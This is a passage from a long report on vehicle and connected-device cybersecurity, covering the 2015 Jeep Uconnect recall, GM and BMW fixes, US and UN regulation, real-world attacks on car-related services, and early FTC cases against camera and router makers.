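Hyundai and Kia tried to use a software update to add what they had left out at the factory, but some of their cars couldn't install the update. Any flaw found after a sale creates the same difficulty, because the maker has to write a repair and then get it into cars that other people own. The 2015 Jeep recall is the easiest case to follow because Fiat Chrysler had to file documents and progress reports on it with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

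### Eighteen months with a known flaw

Fiat Chrysler knew about the weakness in its radios long before two researchers used it to disable a reporter's Jeep on a highway. FCA US (2015), the group's American subsidiary, wrote in a chronology for NHTSA that an outside firm's security test had found the flaw in January 2014. A communications port was open by mistake and accepted commands from unverified senders.

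The radio's supplier, Harman, began work on a repair at once. New cars of the 2015 model year got the first improvements in July 2014 and further ones in January and July 2015. Owners of 2013 and 2014 cars got nothing until July 2015. By then the researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had been in touch with Fiat Chrysler for nearly nine months, according to ICS-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, a notice from a US government cybersecurity team. The rest happened within ten days:

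- *14 July 2015.* A company committee approved free updates and letters to owners, but not a recall.
- *16 July.* Fiat Chrysler put the update online. Owners could download it to a USB stick or ask a dealer to install it.
- *21 July.* *Wired* published its story about the Jeep, and NHTSA asked for a formal recall.
- *22 July.* Sprint, the mobile network that served the cars, tested a block on the open port in one market. It extended the block nationwide the next day.
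- *23 July.* Fiat Chrysler began the recall, number 15V-461, and promised to mail every owner a USB stick with the update.

FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) gives a final count of 1,416,903 recalled vehicles. In it, Fiat Chrysler stated that Sprint's block had ended the long-range risk, leaving a short-range wireless risk, within about 30 metres, for the roughly 3 percent of owners who subscribed to the car's Wi-Fi hotspot.

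Sprint's block on the port was the most useful of these measures because it required nothing from owners. Sprint needed only two days to try it out and apply it everywhere, though preparing it may have taken longer. The block came 18 months after the test that found the flaw. If Sprint could have closed the port in early 2014, there was no good technical reason to leave the cars exposed for that long.

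### A recall without an admitted defect

FCA US gave owners and reporters opposite accounts of the same recall. "No defect has been found," the company announced in its *Statement* (2015), adding that it was acting "out of an abundance of caution". The committee that approved the recall on 23 July decided at the same meeting that the vulnerability was not a defect under US safety law. Yet the company told some owners in an undated letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that it "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety, exists". That is probably standard wording for recall letters.

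Two of Fiat Chrysler's arguments were weak. It stressed that an attack had required "physical access to a subject vehicle". The researchers needed that access during the months they spent developing the attack, but not to carry it out. The company also complained to NHTSA that the agency had asked for a recall despite "confirmation" that the network was closed to attackers. But by the company's own dates, NHTSA asked on 21 July and Sprint did not test the network block until 22 July.

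Fiat Chrysler had a reason not to fight the recall. Within days of it, the company agreed to a $105 million penalty over its handling of other recalls, according to Claims Journal (2015). The article called this recall, 15V-461, the first prompted by cybersecurity.

A year later, the regulator wrote in an enforcement bulletin that software counts as vehicle equipment, and that a product with a software hazard is defective once someone has identified the cause, even if nothing has gone wrong yet (NHTSA, 2016). A recall can therefore be justified even if no one has attacked a car. It is good evidence that a regulator treated a flaw as a safety defect, but it is no evidence that criminals used the flaw.

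### What NHTSA's query found

On 24 July 2015 NHTSA opened a follow-up investigation, RQ15-004, to find out which models had the flaw, whether the repair worked, whether the cars had other vulnerabilities and whether Harman had sold similar radios to other carmakers (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2015).

In September NHTSA (2015) sent Fiat Chrysler several pages of questions. It asked which security standards the designers had used, what every break-in test had found before and after production began, and how a car would detect and record an attack. Some carmakers had not replied when Senator Markey asked about similar matters in 2013, but Fiat Chrysler faced fines of up to $7,000 a day if it failed to answer NHTSA.

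NHTSA closed the query on 5 January 2016, according to SC Media (2016). In its closing summary, which a consumer website reproduces as *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, NHTSA concluded that the repairs by Sprint and Fiat Chrysler appeared to have worked. It also reviewed 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, most of them about the radio, navigation or air conditioning. Three owners reported a stalled engine and one reported that the car had accelerated by itself, but none described the steering and braking effects the researchers had produced. NHTSA did not confirm hacking in any of the 30 cases.

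Owners filed 26 of the 30 reports after the *Wired* story appeared, so many of those owners had probably read about the Jeep and blamed hackers for an ordinary fault. The four earlier reports seem to conflict with Fiat Chrysler's statement to NHTSA on 23 July that it had no complaints related to the flaw. The company may have searched more narrowly at first, then found more when NHTSA later asked by letter for anything that "may relate to" the problem.

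"No confirmed incidents" is also weaker evidence that no cars were attacked than it sounds, because the researchers' attack left almost no trace in the car. Markey's staff had also found that only two of 16 carmakers could detect and respond to a hacking attack.

Claims Journal quotes NHTSA as seeing no reason to suspect that the radios Harman supplied to other carmakers had the same vulnerabilities. NHTSA based this conclusion on technical information from the companies. CIO's *Feds say only Chryslers were vulnerable to hacks via radio* reports that Audi, for example, said its online services ran on separate hardware and that a gateway divided the car's networks. This was the isolation argument again, and NHTSA seems to have accepted it without hiring anyone to test it by attacking an Audi.

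### How many cars got the update

The recall went well by ordinary standards. The table compares it with two others that Fiat Chrysler was running at the same time. One was a small recall of Jeep Renegades with the same radio flaw, and the other covered about a million vehicles whose driver's airbag could go off by itself. The percentages come from the counts in FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-508* (2016) and *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-459* (2017).

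| Report filed | Radio software, 1.4 million vehicles | Renegade radio software, 7,810 vehicles | Airbags, 1.06 million vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 68% | 68% | 47% |
| April 2016 | 75% | 76% | 58% |
| July 2016 | 80% | 82% | 66% |
| October 2016 | 96% | 96% | 71% |

By July 2017 the main radio recall had reached 1,397,612 vehicles, or nearly 99 percent. That was a larger share than the airbag recalls reached, and much of the difference is probably because a USB stick sent by post is easier to deal with than a visit to a workshop.

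The jump in the autumn of 2016 must have another cause. Between the July and October reports, the number of vehicles counted as remedied in the main radio recall rose by 225,000, three times the previous quarter's increase, and the number of Renegades rose sharply at the same time. Fiat Chrysler told some owners of 2014 Grand Cherokees that it had reprogrammed their radios over the air and that they did not need to contact a dealer. Doing this on a large scale in those months would explain the jump, but so would a change in how the company counted repairs. The official total of "remedied" vehicles also includes those that needed no repair on inspection and those returned to stock, so 99 percent is an upper limit on the share of cars that received new software.

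Even after this successful campaign, 62 percent of the vehicles had no recorded repair in late October 2015, three months after the flaw was widely reported. Sprint's block protected the unrepaired vehicles in the meantime.

The Renegades show the value of such a block even more clearly. In a second chronology, FCA US (2015) admitted that it had not known until 3 August that these cars had the vulnerable radio. Sprint had closed the port on these and the other affected cars eleven days earlier. The block therefore covered cars that a recall by letter would have missed, because Fiat Chrysler did not yet know they were affected.

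### General Motors' five years

A network block can also fail. General Motors learned of the flaw in its OnStar telematics unit in spring 2010, when the university researchers who had attacked one of its cars privately told the company and NHTSA. Valasek and Miller had guessed that the car was a Malibu, but Wired's September 2015 account of the repair identifies it as a 2009 Chevrolet Impala.

In 2011 General Motors had the mobile network Verizon stop OnStar units from connecting to any server but the company's own. The researchers soon found that the block did not apply to their Impala after about one in every 10 or 12 restarts, for reasons they never fully understood. They warned General Motors, which adjusted the block, but the adjustment also failed. The team demonstrated the attack for a television documentary in 2012 and for the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in late 2014.

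General Motors finally repaired the units themselves between November 2014 and the first months of 2015, using an over-the-air update. This surprised the researchers, who had believed owners would have to take every car to a dealer. Jeff Massimilla, the company's head of product cybersecurity, told Wired that the company had found a way to update "a system that was not necessarily designed to do so". He also admitted that in 2010 the company "was not structured optimally" to deal with the problem. By 2015 it could repair a flaw in its phone app in two days.

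Stephen Checkoway, one of the researchers, estimated that several million vulnerable vehicles had been on the road. Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego half of the team, saw no sign that anyone else had found the flaw, but acknowledged that a government's hackers could have used it unnoticed.

General Motors issued no recall, so the flaw does not appear in the recall register, and Fox News found no service bulletin about it for the Impala. Owners drove these cars for almost five years with a flaw at least as serious as the Jeep's.

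### BMW's repair by radio

The German motoring club ADAC found BMW's flaw by accident. It feared that independent garages would lose business, so it hired an expert to see what data the cars sent to BMW. The expert discovered that a stranger could unlock a car over the mobile network within minutes. ADAC's *BMW Connected Drive security loopholes* (2015) reports that the flaw affected 2.2 million BMW, Mini and Rolls-Royce cars built between March 2010 and 8 December 2014.

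*Did your BMW just download a security patch?* by Graham Cluley reports that ADAC's expert found the flaw in the summer of 2014 and that ADAC kept it secret until BMW had a fix. At the end of January 2015, BMW was updating the cars over the air to encrypt their connections and check that they were really talking to BMW's server, so no owner had to visit a workshop. BMW Group (2015) called this a "rapid response" and stressed that outsiders could never have reached the driving functions.

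BMW also said in its statement that the cars already used the same encryption for web browsing and some other functions. The company had not applied this standard protection to the commands that open the doors, which is hard to reconcile with careful design from the start.

BMW announced that it had closed the gap "in all vehicles". ADAC warned that the company could not reach cars parked underground or cars whose battery had been disconnected, and that owners could not see whether their car had the new settings. They had to ring a hotline to find out. ADAC called the operation the first "digital recall", but it was not a formal recall, meaning a registered campaign to repair a safety defect. BMW said only that it had informed the German vehicle authority.

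### What made repairs fast or slow

| Maker | Learned of the flaw | Protected cars already sold | Delay | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | Spring 2010 | November 2014 to early 2015 | Nearly five years | Over-the-air update, after failed network blocks |
| Fiat Chrysler | January 2014 | July 2015 | 18 months | Network block, then USB sticks |
| BMW | Summer 2014 | January 2015 | About half a year | Change of settings over the air |

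The ability to update cars remotely explains much of the difference. BMW had it in 2014, and Tesla, which had designed its cars around remote updates, repaired its 2016 flaw within ten days. General Motors had to invent a way to remotely update computers that were already in customers' cars. But remote updates don't explain all of the difference, because Fiat Chrysler had a quick remedy in Sprint's network and did not use it until July 2015.

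Miller thought publicity had prompted the fixes. He told Wired that he and Valasek had staged "this big to-do" because the university team's discreet approach had not had the impact they wanted. The dates give this view some support. Fiat Chrysler released its download five days before the story appeared, knowing that it was coming, and the block and the recall followed within two days of publication.

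Savage replied that publishing in 2010 might have done more harm than good, since General Motors had no way to protect its customers and criminals could have rebuilt the attack. That seems right for 2010, but it is a poor argument for keeping quiet until 2015. Savage said he might choose differently now, and when his team broke into cars through a plug-in insurance device in August 2015, it named every company involved. BMW's case suggests a middle course, in which the finder keeps the flaw secret but the maker knows that an organisation with millions of members will eventually publish it.

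Suppliers and network operators also affect how quickly fixes reach cars. Fiat Chrysler depended on Harman to rewrite the radio's software and on Sprint to close the port, while General Motors depended on Verizon. If a carmaker has not agreed in advance who will repair old software, how quickly and at whose expense, it has to negotiate while its customers are exposed. It is not publicly known whether Harman's contract covered such work for cars already on the road.

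All three companies started with newer cars. Fiat Chrysler improved its 2015 models a year before it offered anything to owners of older ones, BMW began protecting new cars on 9 December 2014 and protected the rest some weeks later, and General Motors fixed later versions of OnStar before the one in the Impala. This order is natural, because software is easier to change on a production line than in cars already sold, but it means existing owners wait longest.

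### Why there have been so few security recalls

When NHTSA published new security guidance in September 2022, it still described the 2015 campaign as the "first and only" cybersecurity recall, according to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Provides Cybersecurity Best Practices for Automotive Industry* (2022). Strictly, there were two, counting the recall of Renegades. Carmakers and equipment makers conduct about a thousand safety recalls a year in the United States, and NHTSA recorded exactly 1,000 in 2023. Security recalls were extremely rare from 2015 to 2022. There seems to be no comparable official count of them from 2022 to 2026, but no later one seems to have become as well known as the Jeep's.

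Dangerous flaws may have been more common than recalls, since companies could fix them without one. General Motors did so with a flaw affecting the brakes of millions of cars. BMW also used its remote link to deal with a later set of 14 vulnerabilities, which Tencent's researchers found between January 2017 and February 2018. BMW of North America's *Security Improvements for ConnectedDrive* (2019) is a service bulletin on them, not a recall notice.

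Many other flaws, such as those that let a thief unlock a car, fall outside the recall system because they endanger property or privacy, not safety. Recalls also do not cover flaws on a company's server, like those at Kia and Subaru, because fixing the server changes nothing in the car.

NHTSA has also not said clearly when a security flaw requires a recall. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Addresses Hacking and Cybersecurity* describes factors the agency proposed in 2016 for judging a flaw, including how much expertise and equipment an attacker would need and how long ago the flaw was discovered. Under the proposal, a flaw that gave remote access to critical systems might be enough to compel a recall. After receiving comments, NHTSA limited the final bulletin to automated driving and similar technology and put off detailed guidance on cybersecurity, while insisting that its legal powers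 covered the subject.

### From promises to audits

Europe instead made security a condition of selling a car, through UN Regulation 155. This United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) regulation came into force in January 2021. The EU applied it to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from 7 July 2024. Great Britain applied it to new types from 1 June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*.

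UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires carmakers to pass two checks. First, an approval authority examines how the company finds risks, tests its cars, watches for attacks and manages its suppliers, and then issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. Second, for each type of vehicle, the authority reads the maker's risk assessment and test results and tests a sample of the protections on an actual car, concentrating on the greatest risks. It can refuse approval or withdraw it later.

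Several of the duties would have mattered in the cases above:

- The maker has to keep monitoring cars after sale, and its duties end only when no vehicle of that type is still in use.
- It has to repair serious vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe".
- Its cars need to keep data that investigators can use after an attack, which the Jeep did not.
- It has to consider threats to back-end servers, including misuse by its own staff.
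- At least once a year it reports what its monitoring has found, including new attacks.

European authorities now ask carmakers for documents to back up the kind of promise about secure design that the Auto Alliance made in 2013. But the regulation still mostly tests a company's procedures, and a company with excellent procedures can sell a car with a serious flaw. The certificate doesn't establish that approved cars are harder to hack. The regulation also doesn't specify how much time is "reasonable". General Motors' five years would presumably fail, but Fiat Chrysler could have argued that its 18 months were reasonable.

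The clearest effect so far has been on old models. CarSifu's *Porsche to stop sales of Macan in EU due to cybersecurity rules* (2023) reported that Porsche was ending EU sales of the petrol Macan because adapting it would have cost too much. Hogg (2024) described European carmakers as "killing off their old models" under the new rules. S&P Global Mobility, a market research firm, checked nine models that the press had listed and found that the regulation was the specific reason for dropping five: the Macan, the Porsche Boxster and 718 Cayman, and the Audi TT and R8. It estimated that making an existing small model comply could easily cost more than a million dollars, so makers had little reason to do it for a car with low sales or near the end of its life.

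Volkswagen gave a similar reason for dropping its small up! hatchback. Thomas Schäfer, head of the Volkswagen brand, said the company would have had to fit "a completely new electronics architecture", according to Cyber Daily. This is the best available evidence that the older designs fell short of what regulators now wanted, but it doesn't show that anyone could hack a Macan. Porsche went on building the petrol model for other markets, and older cars already on European roads stayed there.

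The regulation is also more lenient for vehicle types approved before July 2024. If a maker can show that it could not have developed such a car under the new system, it only has to demonstrate that it "adequately considered" security during development.

The United States relied on voluntary guidance. NHTSA first published its recommended practices in October 2016 and revised them in *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), which "does not have the force and effect of law". Many of the 70 recommendations address failures that researchers had demonstrated. They advise carmakers to separate wireless control units from those for brakes and steering, prevent attackers from reinstalling old and vulnerable software, and ensure that a secret key extracted from one car doesn't give access to others.

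The guidance is much less detailed than the UN regulation on the matters that had slowed repairs. NHTSA declined to define "end-of-life", left the division of duties between carmakers and suppliers largely to their contracts, and ruled the recovery of evidence after an attack outside the document's scope. An American carmaker can ignore the guidance without breaking any rule, although NHTSA can still demand a recall if the result is a safety defect. For that to happen, someone must first find the flaw and report it, as Miller and Valasek did.

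## Incident records: what attackers have done with connected vehicles

Regulators can order a recall over a flaw that no attacker has used, so evidence of actual attacks has to come from police cases, company statements and news reports. Criminals have used laptops to steal cars, and attackers have kept thousands of drivers from starting their engines. The few reports of anyone outside research interfering with a moving car are unconfirmed.

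### Thieves with laptops

In the summer of 2016, Houston police arrested two men and accused them of using a laptop to steal more than 100 vehicles. Graczyk and Krisher report in *Police*, an Associated Press story, that the pair mainly stole new Jeeps and Dodges, which fetch high prices on the black market in Mexico. The men allegedly used pirated software to make each car accept their own key. This required codes from a national database that dealers, locksmiths and garages use to replace lost keys. At the time of the story, Fiat Chrysler did not know how the thieves had got access to the database.

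An arrest doesn't prove the police account of the method, but a surveillance video of one theft supports it. The video showed the thief working at the car, first under the bonnet and then inside, rather than hijacking it remotely. In 2013, Toyota had dismissed attacks through a cable partly because a device inside the car "would be apparent". The owner of a parked car isn't there to notice such a device, though Toyota's argument may reassure someone who is driving.

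The case also partly supports Stuart McClure's prediction that criminals would target companies' databases before cars' brakes. He had expected them to steal customers' personal details, but these thieves allegedly used the data to steal cars.

Such thefts are hard to count because theft claims rarely record how the thief opened the car. The Houston police had run out of leads on one stolen Jeep before federal officers told them that somebody was stealing vehicles with a laptop. Insurers could link the wave of Hyundai and Kia thefts to a method because the missing immobilisers and the online videos made the cause obvious. Those thieves didn't need a laptop or a mobile network, so overall theft rates are a poor measure of how well carmakers have secured their cars' connections.

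Yoni Heilbronn, marketing chief of the Israeli firm Argus Cyber Security, told Graczyk and Krisher that he expected further thefts, malicious software that shuts down a car until its owner pays a ransom, and attacks that disable many cars at once. Argus sold protection to carmakers, so he had a commercial interest in the warning, but attackers have since disabled many cars at once.

### Cars that would not start

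The Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, fitted cars with a device that could stop them from starting and sound their horns, for use when buyers fell behind on their payments. Carlton (2010), in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*, reports that police arrested a 20-year-old former employee on 17 March 2010, two months before Karl Koscher and colleagues published their first experiments on a car. Police said he had used a former colleague's password to disable more than 100 cars or set off their horns. Some owners missed work and had to pay for tow trucks.

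The dealership had closed the man's own account when it let him go, according to a news report quoted in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010). He allegedly began by looking up particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 whose cars had the device and went through it alphabetically. The dealership at first blamed the complaints on mechanical trouble, although somebody had also been changing its records, in one case listing the dead rapper Tupac Shakur as the buyer of a 2009 vehicle.

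Lauren Weinstein had warned in 2007 that a remote slowdown function would tempt hackers and criminal organisations. The suspect in Austin was a former employee who used someone else's password and did not need to exploit a flaw in any car. The harm was limited because the device kept cars from starting but apparently could not stop one that was already moving.

Two attacks in early 2026 hit similar add-on devices and had wider effects. On 26 January, attackers hit Delta, a Russian company that sells alarms for homes, businesses and vehicles. The Record's *Russian security systems firm Delta hit by cyberattack, services disrupted* describes owners' complaints that they could not unlock their cars or turn off the alarms. Delta blamed an unnamed "hostile foreign state" and admitted that its systems could not withstand the attack. Nobody has confirmed who was responsible. Two days later, Cimpanu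 (2026) wrote in *Cyberattack cripples cars across Russia* that it was unclear whether the attackers had only flooded Delta's servers with traffic or had done something worse, such as wiping data.

In March, attackers hit Intoxalock, an American company whose breath testers stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. Courts require people convicted of drink-driving to use them. The attack left thousands unable to drive, according to Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026). In Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* (2026), Nakul Goenka of the security firm ColorTokens said that a central point of control had become a single point of failure.

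The security firm Upguard said the attackers flooded Intoxalock's servers with traffic. If so, they stopped cars without gaining control of anything. Knocking a server offline is much easier than breaking into it, and it strands drivers if a device locks the car whenever it can't complete a check. That design makes sense for a breath tester, because otherwise a driver could defeat it by skipping the check. It is less clear why an ordinary car alarm should keep owners out when its maker's servers fail.

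On 1 September 2022, attackers caused a traffic jam in Moscow without interfering with any vehicle's electronics. They broke into the ride-hailing app Yandex Taxi and ordered drivers to one address in the west of the city. Holroyd (2022), in *Gridlock as hackers order hundreds of taxis to same place in Moscow*, puts the number of taxis in the hundreds. Yandex admitted to "several dozen" in a statement that Newsweek quotes. The company had a reason to give a low number, but the videos Holroyd describes also show dozens. Yandex said it had fixed the flaw.

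The Moscow taxi jam resembled a prank that Elon Musk imagined in 2017, in which someone sends every self-driving Tesla to Rhode Island. The taxis had human drivers who could see the jam and turn round, whereas empty driverless cars might have kept arriving until someone at the company noticed.

### Breakdowns that looked like attacks

Many vehicles have also stopped at around the same time with no sign of an attacker. In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia shut down or refused to start after losing contact with their satellite-linked security system. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) quotes a representative of the dealership group Rolf as saying that "it's possible this was done deliberately". No evidence had emerged to support this, and Porsche had not commented. Some owners restarted their cars after disconnecting the battery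 for up to ten hours.

The following month, a power cut in San Francisco stopped many of Waymo's driverless taxis. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that self-driving cars are generally programmed to stop and request remote help when they cannot determine what to do. He thought the cars' software had probably not failed, and that Waymo had been unable to help so many cars at once. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road.

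Waymo's security page promises that its cars "do not rely on a constant connection to operate safely". A car that stops when its software cannot handle a situation may satisfy that promise for its own passengers. But the cars needed the company's staff to get moving again, so an attacker who could make many cars stop this way at once, or cut off the staff who help them, might block a city's streets without steering any of the cars.

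On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. The Associated Press (2026) reported that police blamed a "system malfunction" and that nobody was hurt. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. One passenger waited after the screen displayed a message that help would arrive within five minutes, then pressed the emergency button and eventually left the car unaided. Reuters (2026) reported that the cause was still under investigation a day after the outage.

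| When and where | What happened | Extent | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2010, Austin | Cars would not start, horns sounded | More than 100 cars | Former employee, according to police |
| September 2022, Moscow | Taxi drivers sent to one address | Dozens or hundreds | Attack on the ride-hailing app |
| November 2025, Russia | Porsches immobilised | Hundreds | Unknown, no evidence of an attack |
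| December 2025, San Francisco | Waymo taxis stopped | Many | Power cut |
| January 2026, Russia | Cars locked or would not start | Unknown | Attack on Delta |
| March 2026, United States | Cars would not start | Thousands of drivers | Attack on Intoxalock |
| March 2026, Wuhan | Baidu taxis stopped in traffic | More than 100 | Malfunction, according to police |

The accidental stoppages help in judging how likely a fleet-wide attack is to succeed, though they aren't evidence of poor security. In San Francisco and Wuhan, many vehicles from one company failed in the same way at the same time, which is what an attacker would want. The stoppages also show that the cause of such an event may be slow to emerge. In the first hours, a driver in a stalled Porsche could not have known whether a fault, a criminal or a government had stopped the car.

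### Has anyone hijacked a moving car?

The reports about Delta come closest to remote hijacking. The Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote that some customers' engines had shut down while they were driving. The Record repeated the claim but could not verify it. If it is true, the attack endangered people in much the same way as the Jeep experiment of 2015. It still might not count as remote hijacking, because the engines may have stopped when the alarms lost contact with Delta, without anyone sending the cars a command.

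None of the other incidents involved a stranger taking over the steering, brakes or accelerator of a moving car. There also seems to be no publicly confirmed case of criminals doing so, although there is no official register to check. In July 2026 Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* discussed this fear without citing a real case. It called remote hijacking "significantly harder than many headlines suggest" and described data theft and the disabling of whole fleets as more realistic, which fits the incidents of 2026.

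Carscoops's explanation is weaker. The site argues that modern vehicles "simply aren't designed that way" and that an attacker would have to get through several layers of protection. The Jeep and the Tesla Model S also had protective layers, and researchers got through them. A better explanation is that these layers make hijacking take a lot of effort.

The evidence on weaponization is similar. F-Secure's claim that the Islamic State group was considering self-driving cars as weapons is evidence of interest, but there seems to be no confirmed case of anyone using a hijacked or driverless car to kill. Defences against hacking can't explain the absence of bombs in hired driverless cars, because planting one would require no hacking.

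The record doesn't fully support either side of the earlier argument. Most people the Government Accountability Office interviewed thought real attacks affecting safety could come soon. Ten years later, the closest thing to such an attack on a moving car is an unverified newspaper report. But the companies' assurances focused on brakes and steering, and didn't cover a driver whose car wouldn't start because a supplier's server was down.

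### When the maker is the suspect

Governments have begun to worry about an intruder who wouldn't have to break in, because the maker already has a way to send the car software. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. As Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025) summarises it, the rule covers two systems:

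- *Connectivity.* This means the hardware and software that let a car communicate with the outside, including its telematics unit, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi.
- *Automated driving.* Here the rule covers only the software.

The software ban was to start with the 2027 model year and the hardware ban with the 2030 model year. Manufacturers with close enough ties to China or Russia could not sell new connected cars in the United States from the 2027 model year, even if they built them there. A separate rule was to cover trucks and buses because their supply chains are more complicated.

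The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) bases its argument on what China and Russia could do. Both governments' laws let them compel companies to cooperate with the security services, so the bureau assumes that they could use a supplier's access to collect data from American cars or manipulate the cars remotely. The bureau didn't have to show that either government had ever misused a car, because the legal test was whether the technology posed an "undue or unacceptable" risk.

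In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, for software updates and diagnostics. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, so "in theory" Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras were not connected to the internet, which ruled out one fear about spying.

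Yutong denied that it could control its buses remotely. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it sent updates only with the operator's approval and that these affected comfort, displays and diagnostics, not the vehicle's controls. This may contradict Ruter's statement less than it appears to, because Yutong was describing what it does with its access, while Ruter was describing what the access would allow. An operator that wants protection against a hostile government has to plan for what the access would allow.

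Ruter compared a Chinese bus that could receive over-the-air updates with a Dutch bus that couldn't, so the test could not show that Chinese buses are more dangerous than European ones. A European bus with remote updates might have given its maker the same power. Tesla and General Motors can also change the software in their customers' cars.

Ruter's remedy was a form of isolation. The Yutong bus was easy to cut off because its critical functions had only one connection to the outside world. Ruter also planned to delay incoming signals to inspect updates before they reached the bus. It warned that this would become harder as buses gained more driver assistance and their systems became more tightly connected. Unlike a fleet operator, the owner of one family car can't do this kind of work.

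The American rule would not have covered Ruter's bus, because it left out both buses and battery management. The bureau had considered regulating battery management until commenters asked for a narrower rule. In passenger cars, however, the ban on Chinese connectivity parts should block the kind of access Ruter found, since a maker has to go through the car's mobile link to reach the battery.

### What an absence of hijackings can prove

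A carmaker might argue that the assurances must have been right because hundreds of millions of connected cars have been on the road for years without a confirmed hijacking. An example with invented numbers shows how strongly such a record can support that conclusion.

Suppose connected cars have accumulated 500 million car-years (one car on the road for one year) without a hijacking, and that hijackings occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per car-year. The expected number of hijackings is then 500,000,000 × *r*, and the probability of seeing none is *e* raised to the power of minus that number. This probability falls to 5 percent when the expected number is about 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3 ÷ 500,000,000, or 6 hijackings per billion car-years.

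That would be a tiny risk, but the calculation assumes that each hijacking is a separate event, which a fleet-wide attack would violate. If one attacker took over a million cars in an afternoon, the rate over the same 500 million car-years would rise from zero to 2 million per billion, more than 300,000 times the bound. The possibility is not far-fetched, since in 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security listed "potential attacks against multiple vehicles at once" among the risks of self-driving cars.

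A clean record that nearly rules out frequent individual hijackings is only weak evidence against a rare fleet-wide attack, because fleet-wide attacks are better counted by fleet than by car. If the hypothetical cars belong to fleets of a million each, 500 million car-years are only 500 fleet-years. With no attacks in that time, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6 percent per fleet per year. If 50 such fleets were on the road, that bound would still allow an attack on one of them about every three years.

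The bounds also assume that investigators recognise every hijacking and that the rate stays constant. If investigators recognise only one hijacking in ten, the first bound rises from 6 to 60 per billion car-years. The rate could also change, as it did for Hyundai and Kia thefts. A calculation based on thefts before 2020 would have been badly wrong about 2021.

### Other explanations for the quiet record

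Good defences probably partly explain why so few attacks on connected vehicles are known, since few criminals have the time or skill that the Jeep attack took. But defences can't explain why there was so little known misuse of company servers. The servers at Kia and Subaru had flaws that took much less work to exploit, yet Kia and the researcher Sam Curry reported no known misuse.

Lack of profit better explains why so few attacks are on record. A thief can sell a stolen Jeep in Mexico, but someone who remotely brakes a stranger's Jeep earns nothing unless he finds a way to demand a ransom. Even remote unlocking is of limited use to a thief, who has to travel to the car anyway and may know an easier way in. If this is the main reason, attacks could increase quickly once criminals work out how to hold a disabled fleet for ransom. Stalkers and people with grudges don't need a profit, and the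 Austin case fits that pattern.

Poor detection could hide some individual attacks. The Jeep attack left almost no trace, and even the Austin dealership did not suspect an intruder at first. A mass attack is much less likely to have gone unnoticed, though people might have mistaken one for a malfunction.

Governments may also have access they are choosing not to use. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that China has placed malicious software on American infrastructure networks for later use. The accusation doesn't concern cars, but an intruder who got into them and waited, doing no visible damage, would not appear in the incident record. Isaac Porche's point that a state would hesitate before an act of war applies mainly in peacetime. If Delta was right to blame a foreign government, that government attacked Delta's customers during a war, when such restraint is weakest.

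## Household and medical devices: botnet measurements, legal cases and recalls

Criminals have found it much easier to make money from cameras, routers and TV boxes than from connected cars. Sellers of these cheaper devices also promised security, usually in a few words on a box or a web page. In the United States these promises count as advertising, so the government can sue a company if its promises mislead buyers.

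### Three advertised claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer-protection law. Its first case against a seller of connected household products concerned TRENDnet, a Californian company that sold home cameras under the name "SecurView". The boxes had a sticker with a padlock and the word "security", and advertisements called the cameras "secure".

The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of TRENDnet, Inc*, alleges that a privacy setting on 20 camera models did not work for almost two years. Anyone who found a camera's address could watch its feed, even if the owner had chosen to require a password. In January 2012 a hacker discovered and published the flaw, and others then posted links to nearly 700 live feeds, some showing babies asleep in their cribs. TRENDnet learned of the breach from a customer who had read about it. It soon released a fix, but owners had to install it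 themselves.

TRENDnet settled with the FTC in September 2013. The settlement required it to stop misrepresenting its security, to give customers two years of free help with the repair, and to have outsiders assess its security every two years for 20 years. The order became final the next year (FTC, 2014). No court ruled on the allegations, though newspapers had already printed pictures from the cameras.

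In January 2017 the FTC sued D-Link, a Taiwanese maker of routers and cameras, after a 2–1 vote by the commissioners, and D-Link fought the case. The company's website had promoted its routers under the headings "EASY TO SECURE" and "ADVANCED NETWORK SECURITY". The FTC alleged that some D-Link cameras had a built-in login with "guest" as both the name and the password, that strangers could take control of the company's routers through a well-known type of flaw, and that a private key for its software had been on a public website for six months.

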